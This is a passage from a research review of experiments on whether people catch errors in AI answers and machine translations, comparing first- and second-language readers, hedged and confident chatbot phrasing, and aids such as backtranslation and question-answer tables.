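Dolgoarshinnaia and Martin-Luengo (2021), in *False Memories in Native and Foreign Languages*, ran a similar experiment with 56 Russian speakers and tested their English. Participants watched a video of a car robbery, then read one witness report in Russian and one in English. False details misled them equally often in the two languages. But the 28 people with higher English scores accepted more false details from the English report than the 28 with intermediate scores (17% versus 9%). The size of this difference is uncertain because the published rates for the two languages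 don't add up to the overall rates in the same table.

Weaker readers may have been less likely to take in or remember the false details, which would also keep those details from misleading them. When asked where a detail from the English report came from, the intermediate group said it was in neither report 19% of the time, compared with 11% for the more proficient group.

Dolgoarshinnaia and Martin-Luengo also discuss an earlier experiment in which bilingual witnesses were more susceptible to misinformation in their weaker language. They object that its researchers measured proficiency by self-assessment and an object-naming task, and naming objects is a poor guide to how well someone understands a text.

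### Why the results differ

Differences in proficiency may explain some of the disagreement, because proficiency could have two opposing effects. A reader needs some proficiency to understand a false claim and more to see what is wrong with it. If so, the people most at risk would be those in between, who understand an answer's conclusion but miss the detail that contradicts it, like the man who understood "fine" but not "haemorrhage".

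These experiments can't confirm this because they included few people with weak English. Geipel and colleagues recruited only people who rated their English at least "good", and excluded those who mistranslated most of a set of key sentences. Dolgoarshinnaia and Martin-Luengo excluded anyone who scored below intermediate. These exclusions make sense for testing whether language affects judgment even when people understand the text, but they leave out misunderstandings, which may be the larger problem for chatbot users.

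Researchers can separate the effect of using a second language from the effect of the particular language and its reputation by reversing the languages. A study of moral dilemmas did this by testing Spanish speakers in English and English speakers in Spanish. Erlich and colleagues' experiment also reversed the languages, and the effect on belief in false stories changed direction. The Hong Kong study and the three memory studies all used English as the second language, so some of their results may be specific to English. That matters less for the Polish engineer, who uses a chatbot in English, than for a Turkish speaker who uses one in German.

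The format of the news may matter too. The loss of discernment was clearest when participants judged headlines, whereas participants in Ukraine who judged full articles showed little or none. This could be because a headline contains few clues, so a reader who misses one has less chance of noticing a problem than with a full article. But most of the Ukrainian participants were also highly proficient in both languages, which could explain the difference equally well.

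### From headlines to chatbot answers

In an experiment on news, researchers ask participants how accurate each item is, which prompts them to doubt it. Chatbot users aren't asked to judge accuracy, and they have usually asked their question because they don't know the answer, so they may also have less knowledge to check it against. These differences both suggest that people would catch fewer errors in ordinary use than in an experiment, whichever language they read. These differences don't show whether the gap between first- and second-language readers would be wider or narrower.

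A false headline may have a sensational tone, which a fluent reader might recognise more easily than a second-language reader. But a chatbot usually writes false sentences in the same fluent style as true ones, so tone helps neither reader. Any disadvantage from missing such clues should therefore be smaller with chatbots. Second-language readers could still miss a contradiction between two parts of an answer, though, and reading a long answer takes more sustained attention than reading a headline.

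A language's reputation may matter less when the same chatbot answers in both languages, since Ukrainians who distrust Russian-language news may be reacting to the people who usually publish it. Reputation could still matter if users believe a chatbot is more reliable in English. The Hong Kong researchers' explanation would apply more easily to chatbots, because it depends on the language in which people formed their doubts and not on who wrote the text.

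Unlike someone reading a headline in an experiment, a chatbot user can ask for a simpler explanation, a translation or a source. This could remove much of the disadvantage caused by mental load, if users know they haven't understood something. But if Białek is right that people are worse at noticing their own likely mistakes in a second language, the users who most need to ask may be the least likely to do so. The chatbot's reply may also repeat the error in simpler words, making it easier to understand and perhaps to believe.

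## Experiments on relying on hedged and confident answers in two languages

Experiments on reliance resemble chatbot use more closely than experiments on headlines do, because participants decide whether to use an answer they believe comes from an AI. Reliance experiments provide evidence about P(accepted, given wrong), the second factor in the undetected-error rate, and especially about how hedges and strengtheners affect it. In the main bilingual experiment, Rathi and colleagues tested the same people in two languages. All of them reported advanced proficiency, so the experiment compares languages rather than levels of skill.

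### What a hedge does in English

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and most participants also saw answers with links from a fictional AI search engine. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. In one group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, the hedges were impersonal ("It's not clear, but"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

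People who saw no hedges gave the same answer as the AI 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often (74.8%) and got more questions right (72.8%). Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. The AI was wrong half the time, and people without it got 74.2% right, so first-person hedges only brought users' accuracy back to about what it would have been without the AI.

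The table shows how often participants in the two hedging groups accepted the AI's right and wrong answers. The last column converts these percentages to d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 56% | 92% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedge | 48% | 89% | 1.29 |
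| Impersonal group, no hedge | 67% | 95% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 52% | 83% | 0.91 |

Both kinds of hedge made people less willing to accept an answer, right or wrong. Neither clearly made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as one would expect when the hedges carry no information about which answers are right. Hedges could help more if the chatbot used them mostly when it was wrong. But people still accepted about half of the wrong answers that came with a hedge, so even then they would miss many errors.

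In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), another experiment with medical questions, participants often used the AI's stated uncertainty as a cue rather than as a calibrated measure of its reliability. One participant complained, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined". If hedges help mainly by prompting people to check the answer, they will help less when people can't read the sources.

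Kim and colleagues tested people only in English and warn that reactions to uncertainty may differ in other languages and cultures.

### Confident answers that are wrong

Rathi and colleagues studied how chatbots express confidence in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They gave 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Models rarely comment on their confidence unless asked, so each prompt included ten example answers, half hedged and half confident. Three people per language rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and the researchers sorted the phrases into weak, moderate and strong. They trained classifiers on these ratings to sort the Llama models' phrases.

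The models' phrasing broadly followed the habits of each language's speakers, such as frequent hedging in Japanese and a preference for moderate phrases ("I believe") in English and French. When GPT-4o expressed its confidence, it hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers and at most 4% of its English ones. It used strengtheners in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German and 80% of its Mandarin.

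The "overconfidence rate" is the share of answers with a strengthener that are wrong:

**overconfidence rate = P(answer wrong, given a strengthener)**

When GPT-4o used a strengthener, its answer was wrong 11.26% of the time in English, 14.85% in Japanese and about 18% in Mandarin, the highest of the five languages. Some of this difference comes from GPT-4o's overall accuracy in each language. Across all the questions, it was wrong 19% of the time in English and 23% in Japanese, so in both languages answers with a strengthener were more likely to be right than its answers overall.

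The larger Llama model's strengtheners didn't help users judge whether its answers were correct. Its confident answers were wrong 36% of the time in English and 53% in Japanese, compared with 33% and 54% for all its answers. The smaller Llama model answered only 23% of the German questions correctly, when guessing would get about 25%. It officially supports German, so a fault in the translated questions or the answer format may be partly to blame. GPT-4o's results are therefore safer to use.

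### The same readers in two languages

For the human half of the study, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilinguals for each of three language pairs: English with French, German or Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few hedges in it. Each participant saw difficult geography questions, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", 30 in English and 30 in the other language. With each question, they saw the opening words of an AI's reply and chose either to use the AI's answer or to look it up themselves later.

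The task comes from a trivia game in *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). Players gain points for relying on a right answer, lose points for relying on a wrong one, and score nothing if they look up the answer instead.

The table gives Rathi and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o, including "overreliance risk", which is the product of the first two rows. The rows below these figures show each language's risk relative to English and the two ratios multiplied to get it.

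| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence rate | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| Reliance on strengtheners | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |
| Risk relative to English | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.57 |
| Ratio due to the model | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.37 | 1.32 |
| Ratio due to readers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.19 |

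The risk of relying on a wrong confident answer was 1.57 times as high in Japanese as in English. GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong 1.32 times as often in Japanese, and people relied on them 1.19 times as often, so the model's errors explain more of the gap than people's reliance does. In French and German, people relied on confident answers less than in English, which partly offset the model's higher error rate.

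### How firm the Japanese figure is

The English reliance rate of 66.34% is an average over all three groups of bilinguals, while the Japanese rate comes from one group, and the groups seem to have differed in how much they relied on the AI in any language. Rathi and colleagues report that the French group treated strengtheners in French and English roughly alike, so its English rate was presumably near 55%. The other two groups would then have averaged about 72% in English. If that was the Japanese group's English rate, the readers' ratio falls from 1.19 to 1.09 and the overall ratio from 1.57 to 1.44. Some difference probably remains, since the Japanese group relied more on strengtheners in Japanese than in English.

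The choice of phrases could matter just as much. Participants saw only five strengtheners in each language, and similar phrases can get very different reactions. In an earlier English experiment, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time. That gap of 32 points is well over twice the 13-point gap between Japanese and English strengtheners. (The published rates go up in steps of four points, so each may rest on only about 25 responses.)

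GPT-4o also often failed to express its confidence in the required form. It used that form in 29% of its English outputs and 77% of its Japanese ones, and the researchers dropped the rest. The two overconfidence rates are therefore based on unmatched sets of answers, even though the original questions were parallel. If GPT-4o was more likely to state its confidence in English when a question was easy, the English rate is too low and the gap between the languages too wide. If it was more likely to do so when a question was hard, the English rate is too high and the gap too narrow.

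Multiplying the two rates also assumes that people would rely on exam answers as they did on geography answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that people relied on the same phrases more for mathematics than for law or philosophy. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, and they take the same phrase to imply a higher probability when the event it describes is common or has severe consequences. People's reactions to hedged answers about geography are therefore a poor guide to how they would react to hedged answers about medicines such as ibuprofen.

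The risk figure also assumes that people accept wrong answers as often as right ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, people who read answers without hedges accepted 88.5% of the right ones but only 67% of the wrong ones, so the figure is probably too high. This could also distort the comparison between languages if people are more discerning in one language than in the other. Muda and colleagues found that bilinguals were less discerning about headlines in their second language. If most of the Japanese group grew up with Japanese, seeing whole answers might help them more in Japanese than in English, which would shrink the gap.

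Participants all reported at least C1 proficiency, so the results do not support conclusions about people like the man who understood "fine" but not "haemorrhage". The results also show no sign of a general second-language effect among proficient readers. If English was the second language for most participants, and using a second language generally increased or reduced reliance, the German and Japanese groups should have shown the same pattern. But the German group relied on strengtheners less in German than in English, while the Japanese group relied on them more in Japanese. Conventions specific to each language and differences between the particular phrases are more likely explanations.

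Rathi and colleagues collected GPT-4o's answers in 2024 and early 2025, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. The model's part of the gap (1.32) is therefore out of date and could now be larger or smaller. The readers' part may change more slowly because it depends on how people interpret phrases, though people's expectations of chatbots also change.

### Counting the answers without a strengthener

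Overreliance risk covers only confident answers. The total for all answers also depends on how common each type of phrase is:

**total = sum over types of phrase of P(type) × P(wrong, given type) × P(relied on, given type)**

In English, 42% of the GPT-4o answers that expressed a level of confidence contained strengtheners, so users would rely on about 3.1 confidently worded errors per 100 such answers (0.42 × 7.47%). In Japanese, 59% of such answers contained hedges, so at most 41% contained strengtheners. If the true share was below 27%, Japanese users would rely on fewer confidently worded errors per 100 answers than English users, even though each confident answer is riskier in Japanese.

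Counting hedged answers could easily reverse this. If, to use invented rates, 25% of the hedged Japanese answers were wrong and people relied on 30% of those, people would rely on 4.4 wrong hedged answers per 100 answers (0.59 × 0.25 × 0.30), more than English strengtheners contribute. Rathi and colleagues found that the Japanese group relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, and argue that this cancels the protection from more frequent hedging. This is plausible, but their risk figure can't confirm it because it leaves out hedged answers.

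The English and Japanese hedges may also not have been equivalent. GPT-4o's most common English hedges included "It could be" and "It might be". Its most common Japanese hedges mean roughly "I think it's X" and "I think X is the correct answer", which would probably persuade more people than "It could be" in English too. The researchers picked raters who agreed with their own coding, in which "I think" expressed weak certainty. Some of the extra reliance on Japanese hedges may therefore come from counting fairly confident statements as hedges.

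In ordinary use, many answers contain neither a hedge nor a strengthener. People rely on these plain answers ("The answer is...") even more than on answers with strengtheners. How readily readers trust plain statements in a language may therefore affect more answers than how they interpret words like "definitely". In the bilingual experiment, people relied on plain answers somewhat less in French and German than in English.

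### Less perceived confidence, more reliance

Terranova and colleagues' Japanese raters gave the most certain phrases lower probabilities than speakers of the other six languages did, which seems to contradict the high reliance on Japanese strengtheners in the trivia task. But the raters judged how sure the AI seemed, while participants in the trivia task decided whether to use its answer.

If a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses, relying on an answer gains points on average whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Suppose a Japanese strengthener conveys 75% confidence and an English one 85%. A player who takes both phrases at face value should rely on both answers, so a phrase can convey less confidence without reducing reliance. The threshold rises when a wrong answer would do more harm than a right one would do good. Someone taking warfarin, for example, should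 want far more than 85% confidence that ibuprofen is safe before adding it.

This explains why reliance needn't be lower in Japanese, but not why it was higher. One possible reason is that people judge a phrase against what they expect from the speaker. In one of their English experiments, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had 50 people play the trivia game with two AI agents. Both agents used 20 moderately confident phrases, but one mixed them with ten strengtheners and the other with ten hedges. People relied on the moderate phrases significantly less when the more confident agent used them.

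If Japanese readers expect frequent hedging, a strengthener may stand out as unusually reliable, while a hedge may seem like ordinary politeness. Both effects would increase reliance. But hedging some answers doesn't always make people rely more on the others. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with unhedged answers about as often when the AI hedged other answers (80% and 85% in the two hedging groups) as when it never hedged (81%).

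The two studies also used different phrases and people, which may be enough to explain the discrepancy. Terranova and colleagues compared small, separate groups of speakers, while Rathi and colleagues tested their Japanese speakers in English too. The difference in perceived confidence was also small. Averaged over all levels of certainty, the raters' intervals ran from 34% to 60% in Japanese and from 39% to 61% in English. Asking the same bilinguals both questions about the same phrases would show whether the discrepancy remains.

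### Experience carried from one language to another

Bilingual users may also judge a chatbot in one language by how it performed in another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, asked people to write two charity advertisements with an AI assistant, one in English and one in Spanish, and varied which came first. Those who started in Spanish then used the English assistant less. The researchers also found moderate evidence that starting in English increased later use of the Spanish assistant.

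An advertisement has no right answer, so this experiment can't show whether people caught more or fewer errors. It suggests that reliance in a language depends partly on experience unrelated to that language. Rathi and colleagues randomised the order of the languages, which stops such carry-over from consistently favouring one of them, but it could still obscure the difference between them.

A Yoruba speaker who gets poor answers in Yoruba might become too suspicious of good ones in English and miss some useful information. Getting reliable answers in English first is more dangerous, because he might then accept answers in Yoruba without checking them, even if the chatbot makes more errors in Yoruba.

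## Experiments with translation users of different proficiency

Researchers measuring whether people catch errors must first know where the errors are. This is easier with translations than with most chatbot answers, because a bilingual expert can compare each translation with the original and mark the errors. People with different levels of proficiency in the original language can then judge the same sentences. Translation experiments therefore give the most direct evidence of how P(accepted, given wrong), the second factor in the undetected-error rate, varies with proficiency.

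Most participants in these experiments read one language fluently and differ in how well they know the other, which determines whether they can check the translation against the original. The man who understood "fine" but not "haemorrhage" struggled instead to understand the answer itself.

A fluency error makes a translation read badly, while an adequacy error changes its meaning. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, cite earlier work in which users reacted strongly to fluency errors but were much less sensitive to adequacy errors in fluent translations. They add that language models now write so smoothly that fluency may no longer help people tell a good translation from a poor one.

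### Finding a lost item in a museum

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. Visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. They saw four of her messages, each with an English translation. For each message, they said whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and rated their confidence in that choice. They then learned whether they had chosen the right picture.

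The first and last translations were correct. The middle two contained errors of one type, which the researchers assigned to each visitor at random.

| Type of error | What the Spanish means | Translation that visitors saw |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency error | I touched the white speakers hanging from the tree | I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol |
| Adequacy error that doesn't affect the choice of picture | I went up to the third floor | Take it to the third floor |
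| Adequacy error that points to the wrong picture | I saw a story come to life | I saw history come to life |

In the last example, the correct picture showed an illuminated storybook and the incorrect one showed a historical speech on a screen. Some mistranslations appeared in both adequacy groups, paired with different pictures. "There were several girls in glasses", a mistranslation of a message about small screens, was misleading only when one of the pictures made it so. The harm from an error therefore depended partly on what the reader had to decide.

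The researchers excluded people who didn't finish or who took part with someone else, which left 452 participants. The table shows the results by how well participants said they knew Spanish.

| Spanish | People | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed adequacy errors | Chose the wrong picture more often after a misleading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
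| High proficiency | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

A group "noticed" an error if it rated translations with that error significantly lower than correct ones. People who knew more Spanish also tended to give higher ratings, so their success at noticing errors doesn't seem to come from general suspicion of the translations.

Surprisingly, visitors with no Spanish didn't notice even the fluency errors. An English speaker can see that "hanging from the aol" is odd without knowing Spanish, and English speakers who checked the material beforehand did detect such errors. Perhaps the visitors saw the strange word but took it for a name, or didn't feel entitled to call the translation wrong.

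Some of these results are uncertain because two of the groups were small. Only about 12 highly proficient people and about 21 people with no Spanish saw each of the three types of error. A real difference can go undetected in groups that small, so a "no" in the first and last rows is weaker evidence than a "yes". The middle group is much larger, so its failure to notice adequacy errors is more convincing. But people described their own proficiency, and "some Spanish" could mean a few remembered phrases or the ability to follow a conversation.

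### Relying on a translation for want of a way to check it

According to the main estimate from the researchers' statistical model, someone who would choose the right picture 90% of the time with a correct translation would do so only about half the time with a misleading one, which is no better than guessing. Misleading translations had less effect on people who knew more Spanish.

Besides spotting the errors, highly proficient visitors could read the Spanish message and ignore the translation, like a chatbot user who already knows the answer. Their correct choices therefore don't prove that they had noticed the error.

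People who knew more Spanish were more confident in their choices, but the type of error had no significant effect on confidence. Visitors misled by a translation were about as confident as those who had read a correct one, so feeling uncertain did not help them tell which translations to doubt.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that people without much Spanish relied on poor translations because they couldn't assess them, rather than because they were sure the translations were right. Participants who saw misleading errors were more likely to say they had compared the English with the Spanish, but comparing didn't help those who weren't proficient. The experiment may exaggerate this reliance, since everyone had to choose a picture and nobody could consult a dictionary or decline to answer. In ordinary life, some people would ask a Spanish speaker.

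Errors also affected people's willingness to use the translator again. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.00 after adequacy errors that didn't affect the choice of picture, 2.90 after those that misled people, and 2.81 after fluency errors. The two lower averages differed significantly from 3.00, but the differences were small. Awkward wording put people off about as much as errors that had led them to the wrong picture, and they knew the picture was wrong only from the experiment's feedback. A traveller who misreads a sign because of a fluent mistranslation may never find out and so have no reason to trust the translator less.

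Museum visitors who volunteer for a language experiment may examine translations more carefully than most people do. The stakes were also low, and the researchers designed the errors to fit the pictures. The results are therefore better evidence of which errors people notice than of how often users miss errors in everyday translations.

### Errors that a reader could notice

*Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Picinini and Castilho, 2025) seems to contradict the museum results. Four professional translators assessed machine translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese, their native language. They first marked errors in the Portuguese text alone, and a week later they did so again with the English beside it. Picinini and Castilho then reviewed all 333 reported errors and judged that 325 of them (98%) were detectable from the Portuguese alone.

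Readers could detect many of these errors from context. In a review of the Great Wall of China, one system switched between three Portuguese words for "wall", including the word for the wall of a room. Another translation turned a "guest" on a shopping website into a hotel guest. But nobody could tell from the Portuguese that a mountain ridge described as "incredible" was "steep" in the original, or that a sentence about needing an account to bid in auctions was missing.

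An error could count as "detectable" even if some translators missed it. In one part of the study, all four translators assessed the same 41 sentences. Without the English, they marked 6, 20, 23 and 46 errors. The translator who marked 6 found 17 when the English was available. So even individual professionals missed many errors or disagreed about what counts as one. The 98% figure also leaves out any errors that none of the four reported.

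The professionals had several advantages over the museum visitors. They knew their job was to find errors, had a detailed list of error types, and read whole documents, so they could notice when one sentence gave reason to doubt another. Visitors saw a single short sentence and were trying to choose a picture. The museum researchers had also deliberately included adequacy errors that made sense in English, whereas the professionals worked with the errors that two commercial systems happened to make in early 2024.

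The two studies are therefore compatible. A careful reader may be able to detect most errors in some machine translations without seeing the original, while a casual reader notices far fewer. The proportion a careful reader can detect also varies with the text. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), which examines translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, warns that fluent output can hide serious errors from anyone who can't read the Greek original.

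### Learning where a translator fails

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people get repeated feedback. They gave 45 people recordings in French with machine translations into English. Of these participants, 13 had basic French, 18 had intermediate French and 14 were fluent.

For each of 16 passages, participants chose which sentences to send for professional retranslation. A computer then used the resulting English text to answer a question. If the computer answered correctly, participants could earn up to 12 points, minus a deduction for each sentence they had sent. They lost 6 points if it answered wrongly because of an error they had left in.

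Fluent participants did well from the start. Those with intermediate French began less well but improved fastest. Those with basic French struggled to learn where the system failed, and increasingly sent sentences for retranslation that didn't need it. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a lower threshold for suspicion than better sensitivity. A lower threshold was reasonable under the rules, because 11 of the 16 passages contained an error that led to a wrong answer. Accepting every translation would have gained 60 points on the other five passages and lost 66 on those eleven.

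Participants responded most to visible signs such as incomplete sentences. The result suggests that even partial knowledge of the original language helps people learn from mistakes, but the groups were small. The researchers also assigned people to groups partly by how well they rated translations in a separate task. "More proficient" therefore partly means "better at judging translations", which makes the link between proficiency and performance less surprising.

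### Four aids for people who can't read the translation

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested four aids for people who can read only the original, such as a nurse giving an English-speaking doctor's instructions to an Armenian-speaking patient. The people in the museum, by contrast, could read the translation but not always the original.

They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72. Each participant saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it. Bilingual annotators had judged half of the translations safe. Participants made each decision first without help, then again with one of these aids:

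- **Error highlights** marked suspect words in the Spanish.
- **A written explanation** from Llama 3, a language model, assessed the translation in one or two sentences.
- **A backtranslation** showed the Spanish translated back into English by Google Translate.
- **A question-answer table** listed questions about the English sentence, with answers from the original beside answers from the backtranslation.

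To measure "appropriate reliance", the researchers combined accuracy with confidence. A right decision counts as plus the person's confidence divided by 5, and a wrong decision as minus that amount:

**confidence-weighted accuracy = average of (+confidence/5 if right, −confidence/5 if wrong)**

Someone who is right with a confidence of 4 out of 5 scores 0.8, and someone who is wrong with complete confidence scores −1. The table shows the results.

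| Aid | Correct decisions, before → after | Confidence-weighted accuracy, before → after | Safe translations accepted, with aid | Unsafe translations caught, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% → 64.7% | 0.16 → 0.24 | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Written explanation | 63.4% → 69.3% | 0.23 → 0.35 | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% → 71.6% | 0.19 → 0.39 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question-answer table | 65.9% → 76.5% | 0.28 → 0.49 | 84.8% | 68.7% |

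Every aid except the highlights significantly improved both measures. People with question-answer tables made the most correct decisions, but they had also done best before seeing the tables. Their accuracy rose by 10.6 points, compared with 11.3 for people who saw backtranslations. The tables' apparent advantage may therefore come from differences between the two groups of people. The two groups' final accuracy didn't differ significantly.

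Without any aid, participants accepted 73.3% of the safe translations and caught 50.9% of the unsafe ones. Their d′ (the standard measure of sensitivity) was 0.64, compared with 1.17 for people with backtranslations and 1.52 for those with question-answer tables. These aids helped people distinguish safe translations from unsafe ones instead of just making them warier. The written explanation helped people catch about as many unsafe translations as the question-answer table did, but people given the explanation rejected nearly twice as many safe ones (29% compared with 15%).

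Half of the translations in the experiment were unsafe, far more than most users would see. If only 10 in every 100 were unsafe and people behaved the same way, they would accept about 5 of the 10 without help and 3 with the question-answer table. They would reject about 24 of the 90 safe translations without help and 14 with the table. The table would therefore prevent more rejections of safe translations than acceptances of unsafe ones, though accepting an unsafe translation might matter more.

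No group made a second decision without an aid, so some of the improvement might come from thinking about each sentence twice. But the gain with highlights was small, which suggests that a second look alone doesn't explain the larger gains.

### Why some aids worked better

The highlights were obviously flawed because they marked words in a language participants couldn't read. One participant called the feature useless because it "doesn't tell me what the highlighted translated words mean". In the French experiment, the highlights marked English text that most participants could read, and they raised accuracy. But Han and colleagues found that the highlights encouraged people to over-rely on them and learn less about the system's weaknesses. A transcript of the French speech was better for learning because it helped people see where an error came from.

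Written explanations were easy to understand but sometimes led people to change a right decision to a wrong one. This happened in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.8% for question-answer tables and 7.2% for backtranslations. Ki and colleagues call these changes "over-reliance", meaning reliance on the aid rather than on the translation. Participants nevertheless rated all three aids equally helpful, averaging 4.39 out of 5 each, so how helpful an aid feels is a poor measure of how well it works.

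The quality of an explanation also depends on the model that writes it. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that models which translate well into widely used languages perform close to chance when judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and that they miss errors more often than they flag correct sentences. The result concerns grammar rather than meaning, but it is a reason not to assume that a model can check a language as well as it writes it.

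### How AskQE generates its questions

A program called AskQE produces the question-answer tables. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, describe how it works:

1. A language model extracts simple facts from the original sentence.
2. A second model removes any fact that the sentence doesn't support. On average, about three facts remain.
3. Another language model writes questions based on the sentence and these facts.
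4. Google Translate turns the translation back into the original language.
5. The model that wrote the questions answers each one twice, using only the original and then only the backtranslation.
6. The program compares each pair of answers.

Suppose a nurse's English instruction says: "Take one tablet twice a day with food. Do not take ibuprofen." The Armenian translation wrongly says "every two days", and so does the backtranslation. AskQE might produce this invented table:

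| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the backtranslation |
|---|---|---|
| How often should the patient take a tablet? | Twice a day | Every two days |
| What should the patient take it with? | Food | Food |
| What should the patient not take? | Ibuprofen | Ibuprofen |

The nurse can see the mistake without knowing any Armenian. AskQE can also reduce the table to a score:

**score = sum of the similarities between paired answers / number of questions**

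If matching answers count as 1 and different ones as 0, the score is 2/3, or 0.67. The nurse couldn't tell from that number alone that the dose was wrong, so the table is more useful to her.

When the researchers planted errors in translations, the score clearly separated spelling mistakes (0.82 on average) from changes of meaning (0.50). The gap was much smaller for errors in real biomedical translations, where the least serious averaged 0.74 and critical ones 0.69. In a simulation with those translations, decisions based on the scores agreed with decisions based on professional translators' error annotations 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for the best of the other automatic measures. No people made decisions in that simulation, so it doesn't measure how much a nurse would benefit.

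AskQE can miss an error if it asks no question about the affected detail. It also has trouble detecting changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small". Like any method that uses backtranslation, it can miss an error that the backtranslation reverses. If a program translates the word "guest" on a website into Portuguese as "hotel guest", the backtranslation may well be "guest" again, and the sender would see nothing wrong. A Portuguese reader could spot that error easily. The sender and the recipient may therefore each notice errors that the other can't.

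Ki and colleagues tested only people who read the original, and say that those who receive the translation would need different aids. *Ouvia* (2026) adapts the question-based approach to speech translation, with questions for recipients.

### Physicians and backtranslation

People often use backtranslation to reassure themselves, according to *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025), and translation researchers have long distrusted it because it mixes errors from two translations. An earlier experiment found that it made users more confident in a translation without improving the translation.

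In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. They showed them 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, with Google Translate's Chinese translations, and asked whether they would give each translation to a patient. The physicians decided first without help, then again with either a backtranslation or an automatic quality label, such as "the meaning of the translation is consistent with the source".

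The quality labels, unlike backtranslations, significantly improved physicians' confidence-weighted accuracy. But physicians with backtranslations were much better at catching the most dangerous errors. For one sentence about the doses of two antibiotics, 94% of physicians with backtranslations made the right decision, compared with 53% of those with quality labels. The labels marked two of nine clinically risky translations as consistent with the original.

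Backtranslation wasn't reliable for every sentence. Only 31% of physicians with backtranslations and 23% of those with quality labels made the right decision about the translation of an instruction for patients to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin.

Physicians with quality labels did better on adequate translations, and those with backtranslations did better on inadequate ones. A clumsy backtranslation can make a good translation look bad, so some of the benefit may have come from making physicians warier of all translations. In Ki and colleagues' later experiment, backtranslations helped people accept more good translations as well as catch more bad ones. The researchers made the translations for that experiment by introducing errors into human ones, so the good ones probably produced cleaner backtranslations. Improvements in translation software may also have helped. The 2023 results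 are therefore more useful as a warning about noisy aids than as an estimate of how well backtranslation works today.

### The cost of correcting AI output

People who notice a problem in a translation may still find it hard to fix. In *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost* (Xiao, Hancock and colleagues, 2025), 45 Chinese immigrants to the United States discussed housing with 45 native English speakers. The immigrants, who rated their English as intermediate on average, wrote in Mandarin, and a program translated their messages into English. Some could only mark each translation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which their partner saw. Others could edit the English before sending it, and a language model offered some of them alternative wordings.

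Editing made the immigrants feel more in control. Their average rating of their agency, or influence over what their messages said, was 4.3 out of 7 when they could only label translations, and 6.0 and 6.1 in the two editing groups. Their partners didn't notice a significant difference. But the partners agreed less at the end of the conversation when the immigrants could edit. Both ranked five housing considerations by importance to the immigrant's fictional family, and the similarity of their rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.57 with labels and 0.34 and 0.33 with editing.

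The researchers suggest that editing in a second language took attention away from the conversation. The thumbs-down labels may also have helped by warning partners which messages might be wrong. The study measured how well partners understood each other and didn't count the translation errors people caught, so its results concern what happens when people act on a suspected error rather than whether they notice one. People often recognise a bad sentence in a second language before they can write a better one. For them, marking the sentence and asking about it may be more useful than rewriting it.

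### From translations to chatbot answers

These results apply most directly when a chatbot translates, summarises or simplifies a document, because the user has an original to compare with the answer. Mao and colleagues showed 306 people original texts beside two kinds of translation, one easier to read and the other closer to the original. For simple stories, people rated the more faithful versions higher. For complex literary and philosophical prose, they rated the two kinds about equally, although the easier versions kept less of the original. The texts differed in more than difficulty, but the result suggests that people may need help comparing a hard document with its summary even when both are on the screen.

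A chatbot's answer to a factual question usually has no original text to compare it with. The closest equivalent is the user's knowledge of the subject, which helps them check the answer as knowing Spanish helped people check translations in the museum. The museum results are therefore better evidence that people need an independent way to check answers than evidence that reading in a second language makes them miss errors.

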